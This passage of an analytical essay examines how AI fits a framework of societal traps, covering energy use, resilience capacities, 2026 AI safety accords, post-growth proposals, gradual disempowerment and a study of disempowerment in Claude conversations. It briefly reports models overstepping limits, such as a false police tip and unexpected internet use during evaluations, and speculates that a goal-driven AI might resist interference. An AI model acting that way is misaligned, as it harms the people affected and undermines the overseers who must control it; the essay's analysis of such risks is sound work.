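The percentages in the main text are consistent with a count of 83 amplifying effects and 4 others, but only a count of 81 and 6 fits the abstract. Globaia's *Navigating the Anthropocene Strait* (2026), an interactive companion to the framework, also gives 81 and 6. The mistake is small, and more than nine in ten of the effects are amplifying with either count.

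That proportion may still exaggerate how much the traps worsen each other. The three authors scored processes that their team had already identified as harmful, and it is easier to think of ways one problem worsens another than of ways it helps. But one trap can also relieve another. Contagion briefly eased overshoot during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed borders, air travel collapsed and carbon emissions fell.

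### Four hubs

Technological autonomy is one of the four traps that Globaia calls hubs, along with division, short-termism and overconsumption. Each amplifies eight other traps. The researchers think that the other three hubs have closed or may be closing, but that AI has only reached the masking stage. Some of technological autonomy's eight links are therefore probably expectations about what AI will do.

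Eight links is also not very unusual. The 81 amplifying links average 5.8 per trap, and if they were placed in the matrix at random, about two traps would get eight or more. Four traps have that many, but the difference between two and four is too small to mean much unless there are good reasons for the individual links.

Globaia names five of the eight traps that technological autonomy makes worse: existential technology, division, the loss of local social capital, disinformation and short-termism. The last two links are simple, since generative AI makes falsehoods easy to produce and recommendation algorithms promote content that gets immediate clicks. The other three are less direct, and Globaia's brief explanations of them are in its own words, not the researchers'.

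### From capable models to weapons of mass destruction

Globaia's reason for the link to existential technology is that autonomous weapons and wider access to biotechnology create more ways to do catastrophic harm.

Making a dangerous virus takes practical skill as well as published knowledge. A capable AI model could supply some of that skill by answering questions and planning the work, as an experienced colleague would. More people could then attempt it, and the risk would rise even if almost none of them wanted to. If one person in a million would release such a virus if able to, the chance that at least one would do so is about 1% among 10,000 able people and 63% among a million.

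The argument assumes that a model can replace experience, which is doubtful. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons suggests that a beginner with excellent instructions may still fail in the laboratory. Developers also try to stop their models from answering such questions. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because no model can supply enriched uranium.

The danger of autonomous weapons comes from their speed. If one army's systems can choose and attack a target within seconds, its rival may feel unable to wait for a human decision and may let its own systems decide too. Each side then has less time to notice a false alarm.

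### From feeds to division and lost trust

Globaia supports the link to division by stating that algorithms built to hold people's attention "have measurably destabilised politics in several countries". The division trap is about conflict between countries, so the argument needs another step linking domestic politics to international conflict. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues supply one when they discuss polarisation. Feeds promote whatever keeps people watching, often something that makes them angry. Voters then become more hostile to their political opponents, and governments with divided electorates find it harder to compromise with other countries.

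The researchers say only that this could "potentially" happen. Their evidence for the earlier steps is that political polarisation and social media use are correlated in many countries, but this could also be because angry people spend more time online. Globaia's wording is too strong for that evidence. Competition over AI is a more direct route to division, since American limits on chips for China already cause tension regardless of what voters see on social media.

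Local social capital is the trust and habit of mutual help among people who live near each other. Globaia argues that algorithmic feeds outcompete other activities for people's time. As an algorithm gets better at predicting what will hold someone's attention, that person spends more of the evening scrolling and less with neighbours or at a club. Trust depends on repeated contact, so it declines, and fewer people are ready to act together when the street floods or the school is about to close. But scrolling may replace television rather than time with neighbours, and Globaia acknowledges that researchers dispute whether digital life causes the decline in trust.

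The links to division and to local social capital both depend on recommendation systems, which were common long before AI agents. An agent that can complete a freelance project doesn't obviously make either link stronger. Polarisation on social media also comes under both technological autonomy and the loss of local social capital, so to that extent the matrix records a single phenomenon as one trap worsening another.

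### Does AI's energy use worsen overshoot?

Overshoot is not among the five traps Globaia names, but a link from AI to overshoot is easier to check because much of it is measurable. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That was 17% more than the year before, and use at data centres built for AI rose by 50%. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

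In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November it projected 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the 515 TWh rise. AI's share of the rise is therefore about 386 TWh, or 1.2% of world electricity demand in 2030. Even if coal supplied all of this, at roughly a million tonnes of carbon dioxide per TWh, it would add only about 1% to the world's present emissions from energy. The true figure should be lower, because the IEA expects all data centres to account for about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

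The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. At a tenfold reduction each year, it would take three years for a task that needs 1,000 times as much energy to use only what a text answer uses today.

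AI can also reduce energy use, for example by adjusting industrial processes to waste less. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, over nine times AI's extra electricity use in 2030. But the saving depends on removing barriers to adoption, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the largest one. AI may also speed up economic growth, which the agency thinks could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035.

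| Effect of AI | Change in world energy use |
|---|---|
| Extra electricity for AI facilities, 2025 to 2030 | +0.3% |
| Faster economic growth, by 2035 | +1% to +4% |
| Savings from known uses if the barriers fall, by 2035 | −3% |
| Rough total | −1.7% to +1.3% |

The rows cover different years and may overlap, so the total is only a rough guide. If companies achieve half the savings, the total becomes −0.2% to +2.8%, so AI could ease overshoot or worsen it. The electricity for AI's own data centres is the smallest of the three effects. An economy that turns every productivity gain into more production matters more. Energy policy probably matters even more, since the IEA finds that policy and energy technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

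Infrastructure lock-in is a slower route to overshoot. American data centre developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power plants, and about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To be reliable, they need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Once the plants are built, their owners will want to recover the cost. But data centres may also install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could help grids handle more wind and solar power.

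On these numbers, "neutral or uncertain" would be the right score for AI's effect on overshoot. But that label also covers pairs with no effect, and AI's effect on overshoot deserves much more attention than those pairs because it might be large in either direction.

### What pairwise scores leave out

The matrix is useful as a list of questions, but much less useful for judging how the whole system behaves. The three authors had to consider every pair of traps, including ones that specialists in a single field would probably never compare, and other researchers can test each answer separately.

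The most obvious gap in the matrix is the size of each effect. An AI-assisted pandemic might kill millions, while a better social media feed might lead the people on one street to stop holding a summer party, yet both links could get the top score for amplification. Size matters even more when two traps worsen each other, as Globaia thinks division and disinformation do. If an increase of 1 in either trap adds 0.5 to the other, an initial increase of 1 in division grows to about 1.3 as the effects pass back and forth, shrinking each time. If each adds 0.9 instead, it grows to about 5.3, and if each adds 1 or more, it never stops growing, but the matrix would show all three cases the same way.

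Indirect effects are also hard to see. Globaia lists a link from division to existential technology, because rival blocs build weapons to deter each other. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI worsens existential technology directly by 0.1 and division by 0.5, and that each unit of division worsens existential technology by 0.6. The indirect effect through division is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, three times the direct effect. A government that looked only at the direct link would put all its effort into laboratory security and miss most of AI's effect on existential technology.

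Traps can also combine. In *Global Polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023) point out that causes acting together may have effects very different from the sum of their separate effects, and that the number of possible combinations rises steeply once three or more systems interact. With fourteen traps, there are 1,092 ways for two of them to act jointly on a third, six times the number of pairs the traps team scored. Jonathan Donges co-wrote both *Global Polycrisis* and the traps paper, so at least one member of the traps team knew this problem well.

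Lawrence and colleagues also describe crises that share a cause, which they call a common stress. Two traps may grow together because something else drives both, and an observer could easily think that one is worsening the other. Cheap smartphones, for example, may have helped feeds spread and also given people other reasons to stay at home.

Finally, the scores do not show when each link takes effect. *Understanding polycrisis* (2025) stresses that some risks build up over decades while others arrive almost instantly. An engineered virus could spread in weeks, but a gas plant built for a data centre would add to warming for as long as it ran. Someone deciding what to do first would need to know which links are already active, but the matrix does not distinguish them from links that may appear in twenty years.

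### Why acting on a hub might not help

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that dealing with a couple of the traps "could help alleviate several others", and they put the four hubs first. Globaia claims more confidently that addressing any one hub would weaken several others. Its interactive companion lets visitors reduce a trap's strength and watch a ship pass more safely, though Globaia describes this as an educational visualisation, not a predictive model.

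The number of links is a poor guide to where effort would do the most good. Suppose a hub worsens eight traps, each by 0.1% for every 1% it grows, while another trap worsens only two, but by 0.6% each. Shrinking the hub by 10% would ease the eight traps by a total of 8 percentage points, while shrinking the other trap by 10% would ease its two by a total of 12. The hub might also be much harder to shrink.

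The scores also describe what happens as a trap grows, and the effect may not reverse when the trap shrinks. If AI helped a government build a new weapon, the weapon would still exist after the government switched the AI off. Neighbours who stopped meeting years ago may not start again just because their social media feeds become less engaging. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that when many causes act at once, it is hard to predict which policy will matter and when.

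The effect on other traps also depends on how people act on the hub. A limit on AI that all the major powers accepted might reduce the danger from weapons and improve relations between those powers. If one country imposed the same limit on its rivals, it might slow AI just as much but worsen division. Either limit could also reduce the energy savings from AI, which would leave overshoot worse than it might have been.

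The case for starting with technological autonomy would be stronger if researchers showed that reducing it had helped somewhere. For example, several cities might restrict recommendation feeds and then see trust between neighbours recover, while it did not recover in similar cities nearby. That would be better evidence for one of the eight links than the matrix provides for any of them.

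## What societies can do to leave the trap

Animals leave evolutionary traps only through natural selection, learning or human help, but a society can also change course on purpose. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call this ability evolvability, borrowing biologists' term for an organism's ability to evolve in response to new circumstances. They redefine it for modern societies as a set of cognitive, social and ecological capacities. They also connect it with resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, adapt to change and, if necessary, turn a system into a different one.

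### Five capacities and what they might mean for AI

The researchers propose five capacities, with examples mostly from climate policy and economics. They do not discuss AI here. They come closest when they call foresight vital for avoiding technology traps and warn that geoengineering (large technical interventions in the climate) could make those traps worse. Readers therefore have to infer what the capacities would mean for AI.

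| Capacity | What the researchers propose | Application to AI (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising traps | Include traps in global policy and set goals for leaving them | Agree which kinds of dependence on AI are unacceptable |
| Measurement and foresight | Track well-being and nature as well as economic output; predict future traps | Record incidents; test whether staff can still work without AI |
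| Reorganising and innovating | Reform or phase out institutions that keep a harmful course going; try social and nature-based solutions | Change who approves automated systems; let people appeal to a human |
| Preparing for surprise | Keep variety, spare capacity and designs that are easy to rearrange | Keep trained staff; buy from developers whose products differ |
| Navigating conflict | Use diplomacy; build coalitions of willing governments and companies | Agree on limits so that no developer has to hold back alone |

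Goals can achieve very little if they are the wrong kind. The researchers welcome the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals but have several criticisms. Countries can pick the goals they like, and nobody penalises those that do nothing. Governments may also confuse relative goals, which require only improvement, with absolute ones, which set a threshold. The same confusion is easy to make with AI. If a new model breaks its restrictions half as often as the old one, that is relative progress, but if customers give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents still rises fivefold.

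Preparing for surprises costs money that looks wasted until something goes wrong. The researchers recommend "no-regrets" policies, which are worth having whatever happens. Securing hospital computers against attack is an example, because attackers exist with or without AI. Paying a full second staff in case the diagnostic software fails would not qualify, but having every doctor work without the software for a few weeks a year would be a cheaper compromise, and it would also show how much skill they had lost.

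The warning about geoengineering applies fairly directly to using one AI model to monitor another for misbehaviour. A company that does this is responding to a technical problem with more technology, which is how the innovation loop starts. The monitor may still be worth having, but people may come to rely on it without knowing what it misses.

Conflict is probably the hardest of the five, because humanity has no outside rival to unite it. The researchers think shared stories could help, with the Earth as a common friend and the hostility of outer space as a common enemy. Outer space seems unlikely to motivate many voters. Uncontrolled AI would make a more convincing enemy, but governments also fear that a rival will build powerful AI and keep it under control, which divides them.

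### A test of 23 capacities against the traps

The traps study did not test whether such capacities would be enough. Søgaard Jørgensen and five co-authors tried to do so in a 2026 follow-up in the journal *Global Sustainability*. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Beyond Iran*, their advice is that societies must simultaneously adapt to disruption and change the systems that cause it.

The researchers compared 23 resilience capacities with every trap, 322 pairs in all, and counted only direct effects. Fourteen were adaptive capacities from a 2003 list, such as remembering how people got through past crises, and nine were transformative capacities from a 2014 list, such as building a coalition for change. Two researchers coded the pairs and wrote a short reason for each code, a third reviewed their work, and the three settled disagreements by discussion.

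| Code | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed | The capacity can prevent or limit the trap | 23 |
| Coevolutionary race | The capacity works against the trap, and the trap undermines the capacity | 23 |
| Threat | The trap undermines the capacity | 10 |
| Ambiguous | The effect depends on circumstances | 6 |

These counts come from Globaia's trap-by-trap lists, which add up to 62 pairs. Globaia gives the total as 72, perhaps because it also counts the ten capacities that the researchers expect to help against traps in general.

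Ten traps undermine 18 of the capacities, including all nine transformative ones. In half of the 46 cases where a capacity helps counter a trap, the trap also weakens that capacity. For example, a public that learns well can recognize disinformation, but disinformation also makes learning harder. The Stockholm Resilience Centre concludes that societies often have to keep adapting just to preserve their ability to act.

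A trap has 3.3 helpful links on average. Overshoot has none, and technological autonomy has one, which Globaia identifies as "selecting innovations", or deciding together and with foresight which inventions deserve serious investment and which would deepen a trap. Three other capacities have an ambiguous relation to AI: working out what causes a problem, imagining better futures, and combining different kinds of knowledge. AI could presumably help with these or do them badly.

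### Why AI has only one defence on the list

The AI trap has only one helpful link out of a possible 23, which may reflect the method more than AI itself. If the 46 helpful links were spread at random among the 322 pairs, about two of the fourteen traps would have at most one, which matches the actual count of two.

The lists are also old, and they come mostly from small and medium-sized cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone studying how a community manages its forest has little reason to list the ability to inspect software or switch it off. Carl Folke and Michele-Lee Moore, who helped write the two lists, also co-wrote the follow-up, so it partly tested the team's own earlier work. The researchers expect large-scale studies to find more capacities, for example in global institutions.

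Some of the coding is also debatable. The coders relied mainly on short descriptions of the traps, and the one for technological autonomy is a single sentence. One capacity on the list is asking what a system actually does, including effects nobody designed. The coders counted this as a defence against chemical pollution but not against AI, yet it is how researchers discovered that American health software was underestimating how ill Black patients were. The coders also left out learning from trials, although Anthropic cut its models' internet access during internal evaluations after learning what they were doing there. A different group of coders could easily have given AI three or four defences.

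The same coding probably understates the harm AI can do to these capacities, because it covers only direct effects. If AI strengthens disinformation, for instance, and disinformation weakens learning, the coders would record only the link from disinformation to learning. They therefore found no capacity that technological autonomy undermines directly, although the same research programme counts that trap as a hub. Globaia names five traps that AI makes worse, and together they undermine 13 of the 18 threatened capacities.

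The follow-up shows that resilience research offers little that is specific to AI yet, since selecting innovations is a defence against all five technology traps. It does not show that societies are nearly helpless against AI. Stockholm Resilience Centre says it remains uncertain whether the capacities are enough for technology that changes this fast.

### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

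Governments and companies are already acting without waiting for resilience research. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent board members to make sure that any problems found are fixed.

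The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now accepted. Each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

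In the framework's terms, the accord is mostly measurement. It could be valuable because an outside auditor may find incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet. But each company hires its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Like the Sustainable Development Goals, the accord has no penalties for inaction. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accept that laws might eventually make sense.

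The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems without authorization. These dangers are serious but make up only part of the technological autonomy trap. For example, hospitals could lose the ability to read scans without AI even if every model passed its audit.

Britain's plan is more ambitious but less advanced. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Burnham wants to make AI safety central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a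 group of large economies.

Incident reporting might have let the Philadelphia police hear about Claude's false tip sooner. Human intervention is harder to guarantee by agreement, because it needs people who can still do the work. The compact's main advantage is that its forum, the G20, includes both the United States and China. A deal there could limit the rivalry between them, which an accord among American companies cannot do. The compact is still a proposal, and the two governments have strong reasons to distrust each other.

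Neither plan provides a way to decide that some kind of AI should not be built or sold at all. Making such decisions would be a form of selecting innovations, the only capacity coded as a defence against this trap. There may be little time to start. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, that Burnham read to the committee. In it, the institute warns that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that this seems to be speeding up development, and that nobody knows how far it will go.

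The follow-up codes selection as being in a race with the growth-for-growth trap. This is plausible, because a government that judges inventions by how much growth they bring will reject few of them.

### Can AI serve human needs in an economy built for growth?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI is unlikely to serve human well-being unless the economy changes first. They belong to post-growth economics, a school that wants wealthy countries to stop treating growth as a goal and to pursue well-being within environmental limits. In their view, the present economy serves neither human well-being nor the environment. AI companies work within that economy, which rewards profit and speed, so good technical work alone is unlikely to make their systems serve well-being.

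At one point they write that building human-level AI in such an economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources to use up. This is not convincing. Companies train their models to predict text and then reward answers and actions that people or automatic tests rate highly, rather than training them to raise GDP. A model may well learn bad goals from this training, but it does not copy them from its developer's business goals.

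The argument is stronger as a point about incentives. A company that tests its models longer may lose customers to one that does not, as OpenAI complained after its own pause. Incentives also influence what developers ask a system to do. For example, they may ask it to predict a patient's costs instead of their illness.

Growth and profit explain only part of the danger. The American and Soviet governments raced to build nuclear weapons in state programmes that had no profit motive. O'Neill and colleagues see a strong case for nationalising AI development or putting it under an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. An international laboratory might ease the competition, but if two rival countries each nationalised development, a commercial race could easily become a military one.

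### Enough instead of the most

Their first remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any of them to the extreme. They illustrate it with the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram in which a good economy stays between an inner ring of human needs and an outer ring of environmental limits.

Suppose a city is choosing between three plans for using AI, and people need at least 5 points of everything in the table (the scores are invented).

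| Plan | Income | Health | Company of others | Total | All needs met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 3 | 23 | No |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | Yes |

A city that maximised income, or the total, would choose plan A. Satisficing rules it out, because no amount of money makes up for isolation. Plans B and C both pass, but B is better in every respect. O'Neill and colleagues insist that satisficing means more than stopping at the minimum, yet they don't explain how to choose between plans that pass. The obvious answer is to pick the best of them, which is optimisation within limits.

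"Enough for everyone" seems a safer goal for a very capable AI than "as much as possible", but it is not safe in itself. A system told to make sure that everyone has enough might still resist anybody who could interfere, since interference would make success less certain. Developers would also have to get the system to adopt this goal and not a similar one, a technical problem that the economic argument was supposed to make secondary.

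Resource caps are more practical. Suppose new chips halve the energy a task needs, and customers respond to the lower price by ordering three times as many tasks. Total energy use rises by half. With a cap at the old level, the number of tasks could double but not triple. An energy cap is a sound way to protect the climate, but it hardly limits what AI can do. The energy needed for a given task has been falling so fast that developers could stay under a fixed cap and still do far more work every year. A "compute budget", which limits calculation instead of energy, would restrict them more. It would also have to tighten over time, because developers keep finding ways to make smaller models equally capable.

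O'Neill and colleagues also want governments to favour tools over agents. They borrow the philosopher Ivan Illich's distinction between tools that increase people's independence and tools that make people dependent. In their view, AI increases independence when it helps a person solve a particular problem, and creates dependence when it makes decisions for people. They cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

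A system that cannot act would not have sent a false tip to the police. But tools create dependence too. The Polish doctors made every decision themselves when they used their software, and they still seem to have lost some of their skill. Preferring tools to agents therefore reduces the risk of losing control of a machine, but does much less to prevent the loss of skill.

Their idea about work comes closer to real selection. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the less satisfying ones. In estimates from 2023, which account for generative AI, this pattern weakened or even reversed. They would use AI for work that people dislike, keep it away from work that people value, and spend the gains on guaranteed jobs in fields such as care and education. A government or a trade union could ask nurses and teachers which of their tasks they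 dislike, although they would not all agree.

One of their suggestions, using advanced AI to help distribute goods by need instead of price, would make the trap worse. They think such AI might understand people's needs well enough to do this, with citizens voting on the options. Such an economy would depend on AI far more than today's does, and if the system turned out to be harmful, society might no longer have a price system to return to.

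### Living standards and rivals who don't follow

The most common objection to post-growth economics is that growth made people better off. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues agree that growth greatly raised living standards in many parts of the world. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, go further and believe that everything good comes from growth.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that they aim their criticism at wealthy countries, where people's needs are mostly met and more income adds little to well-being. In the traps study, life satisfaction also levels off as countries get richer. But the curve would flatten like that even if every doubling of income added the same amount of well-being. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year would then help as much as going from $5,000 to $10,000. An extra dollar would still do some good at $50,000, but only a tenth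 as much as at $5,000, which is a strong argument for sharing.

Some needs also remain unmet in rich countries, such as the need for better cancer treatments. O'Neill and colleagues themselves expect that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs, which a strict limit on computing might delay. The limit could exempt medical research, but many general models are used for both medicine and advertising.

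This objection is much stronger against ending growth than against limiting AI. A government could cap the power that data centres use, or ban automated hiring that gives applicants no right of appeal, while the rest of the economy grew as before. People who find post-growth economics too costly can still adopt these remedies from it.

Competition is the more serious difficulty. Globaia notes that when blocs are rivals, the first country to give up growth loses, and with AI it could lose quickly. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI models can complete with 80% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, a country that stood still for two years would fall behind by a factor of about eleven on this measure. Its rivals might gain military and commercial advantages, and its citizens would probably use the foreign models anyway.

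O'Neill and colleagues propose that nations govern AI as a global commons, through many overlapping authorities instead of a single one. This would solve the problem if the leading countries took part, but getting them to do so is difficult, and climate talks are not an encouraging precedent. Because even high-income countries are not on course to meet their climate targets, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also put some hope in smaller coalitions of willing governments and companies.

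The remedies differ greatly in how much they depend on other countries. A country benefits from keeping its doctors' skills in practice, and from granting a right to appeal against decisions made by software, whatever China or the United States does. It can do both alone and at modest cost. But a country that adopted a compute budget alone would bear the full cost and still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

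## How gradual disempowerment is supposed to work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of humanity's influence over society rests on people being needed, and that AI may gradually take this influence away. They call this gradual disempowerment. People can usually influence an institution that needs them by asking for changes, threatening to leave, or refusing to do something they think is wrong. A hospital that keeps its doctors in practice, for example, continues to need them, so they keep this influence. The paper comes from AI safety research, where most work on catastrophe has concerned AI systems that abruptly seize control.

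### The argument in six steps

People control institutions partly through explicit mechanisms, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think an implicit mechanism matters too. An institution that cannot run without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people's work, attention and consent.
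2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles.
3. Competition rewards the companies, media producers and governments that switch to AI, and those that hold back lose ground.
4. As institutions come to depend less on people, they respond less to what people want.
5. People who have lost influence in one domain are less able to defend it in the others.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process, and the loss becomes permanent.

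Step 2 already has some support, since AI agents have quickly become much better at real freelance projects. The argument depends most on step 4, which is much harder to establish because institutions may also serve people out of habit, legal duty or genuine concern. Step 6 turns a serious social problem into an existential risk, meaning a danger of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

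The whole chain can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the last five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of reaching the end would be about one in three, which would still be alarmingly high for a permanent loss.

### The economy, culture and the state

Suppose an insurance company employs 500 clerks in a small town. (This example is invented, as is the one about the companion app below.) The clerks spend their wages on housing, food and childcare, so local builders and shops provide these things. Then the company buys software that settles claims, and the money it spent on their wages goes to computing and shareholders instead. Data centres become more profitable to build, so builders put them up where they might have built flats. Nobody meant to harm the clerks, but they can no longer strike and have little to spend, so what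 they want matters less to the company and the builders.

The mechanism in culture is a kind of selection among ideas. An idea that ruins its followers has usually spread badly, because ruined people cannot work, raise children or recruit others. A sect that told its members to stop farming, for example, would not last long. If AI does the farming and other work, and also produces and spreads most of the culture, this limit disappears. A companion app could then gain users by persuading them that human friends are not worth the trouble. The users might become too withdrawn to hold a job, but employers would not need their work. Even *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of largely critical notes on the argument, accepts that culture becomes more dangerous without this limit.

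Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, which gives rulers a reason to avoid provoking protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and can afford to neglect their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

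Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still serves its people well. But Norwegians also work and pay income tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its citizens altogether.

The insurance clerks also show how losses in one domain weaken people in the others. Without wages, they have less money for a political campaign. If their neighbours see or hear material blaming the clerks for their own troubles, the clerks will find fewer allies. A government that no longer needs their taxes can then ignore them with little political risk.

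### No hostile AI and no sudden jump

Like the American health software that predicted patients' costs, the systems in these examples did what their owners wanted and had no aims of their own. Training them to be more obedient might even have made things worse for the clerks, because employers are quicker to replace staff with software they can trust.

The process can also be slow. If AI took over 5% of the remaining human roles each year, people would still hold about half of their current roles after 14 years and a tenth after 45. No single year would stand out as the one in which humanity lost control, and each purchase of an AI system would seem sensible to the buyer.

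However, AI does eventually have to become good at almost everything. If people were still needed in a tenth of today's roles and nobody else could fill them, those people could have a great deal of power, just as a few air traffic controllers can close an airport. But the other nine tenths of the population would not share that power and would have to hope it was used well.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

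Kulveit and colleagues first propose measuring AI's influence. Economists already track the share of income that goes to wages, and researchers could similarly track how much of a country's culture AI produces and how many public decisions it makes. They also want to limit AI's influence directly. Governments could require a person to approve critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax the revenue from AI to support people and keep them involved in important sectors.

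Other proposals would make people more effective through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that each argue faithfully for one person's interests. The researchers also call for work on aligning whole societies of people and AI systems, since aligning each model separately may not be enough.

Like a compute budget, limits on automating decisions probably need international agreement, because rivals could automate the decisions that a cautious country leaves to people. AI delegates avoid this problem because they help people keep up. But a citizen whose delegate answers 500 government consultations a year cannot check what it wrote, and so comes to depend on AI, which the delegate was meant to prevent.

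*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects on more basic grounds to keeping people in charge of decisions. People are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want. This is persuasive for any single decision, but handing over every decision is riskier because people may have no way to take control back if the AI turns out to be less well aligned than they thought.

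The same notes suggest leaving most of the work until later. A gradual danger becomes easier to understand as it develops, and researchers will have better AI to help them. But if step 4 is right, the power to respond shrinks in the meantime. Measurement seems worth starting now either way, since nobody can collect the figures for 2026 in 2040.

### Small harms and a final shock

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the electricity stays on and the economy may even boom. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes a gradual route to collapse. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI harms wear down a society's resilience until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. The more familiar "decisive" hypothesis is that one extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe.

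Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and each lasting harm from AI reduces that limit by 1. A shock of size 4 does no permanent damage after six such harms, but it causes collapse after seven. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss the earlier harms, which are most of the cause.

The method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A local disturbance spreads along connections, grows as one failure sets off others, and may push the whole system over a threshold. For example, the failure of one power station can overload the next. Kasirzadeh applies this idea to the economy, politics and the military together.

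A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the process. It is called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can enter homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it hard to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

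Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse, because vaccines and knowledge spread through the same connections and most economies recovered. The scenario also assumes that all the failures happen together, so it shows that such a path is coherent but not how likely it is.

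Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of the most advanced AI systems and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. This would also bring together researchers who study bias or surveillance today and those who study extinction, two groups that have often worked apart.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

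Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the researchers behind the disempowerment argument, have since worked with two Anthropic researchers to look for disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that those people believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

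A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. They had a Claude model rate conversations on four levels from none to severe. Telling a user who believes in a government plot that the plot is real would count as severe. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard, since always answering "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

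About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A smaller number of cases showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

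Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year. They cannot say why, though a change in who leaves ratings may be part of the reason.

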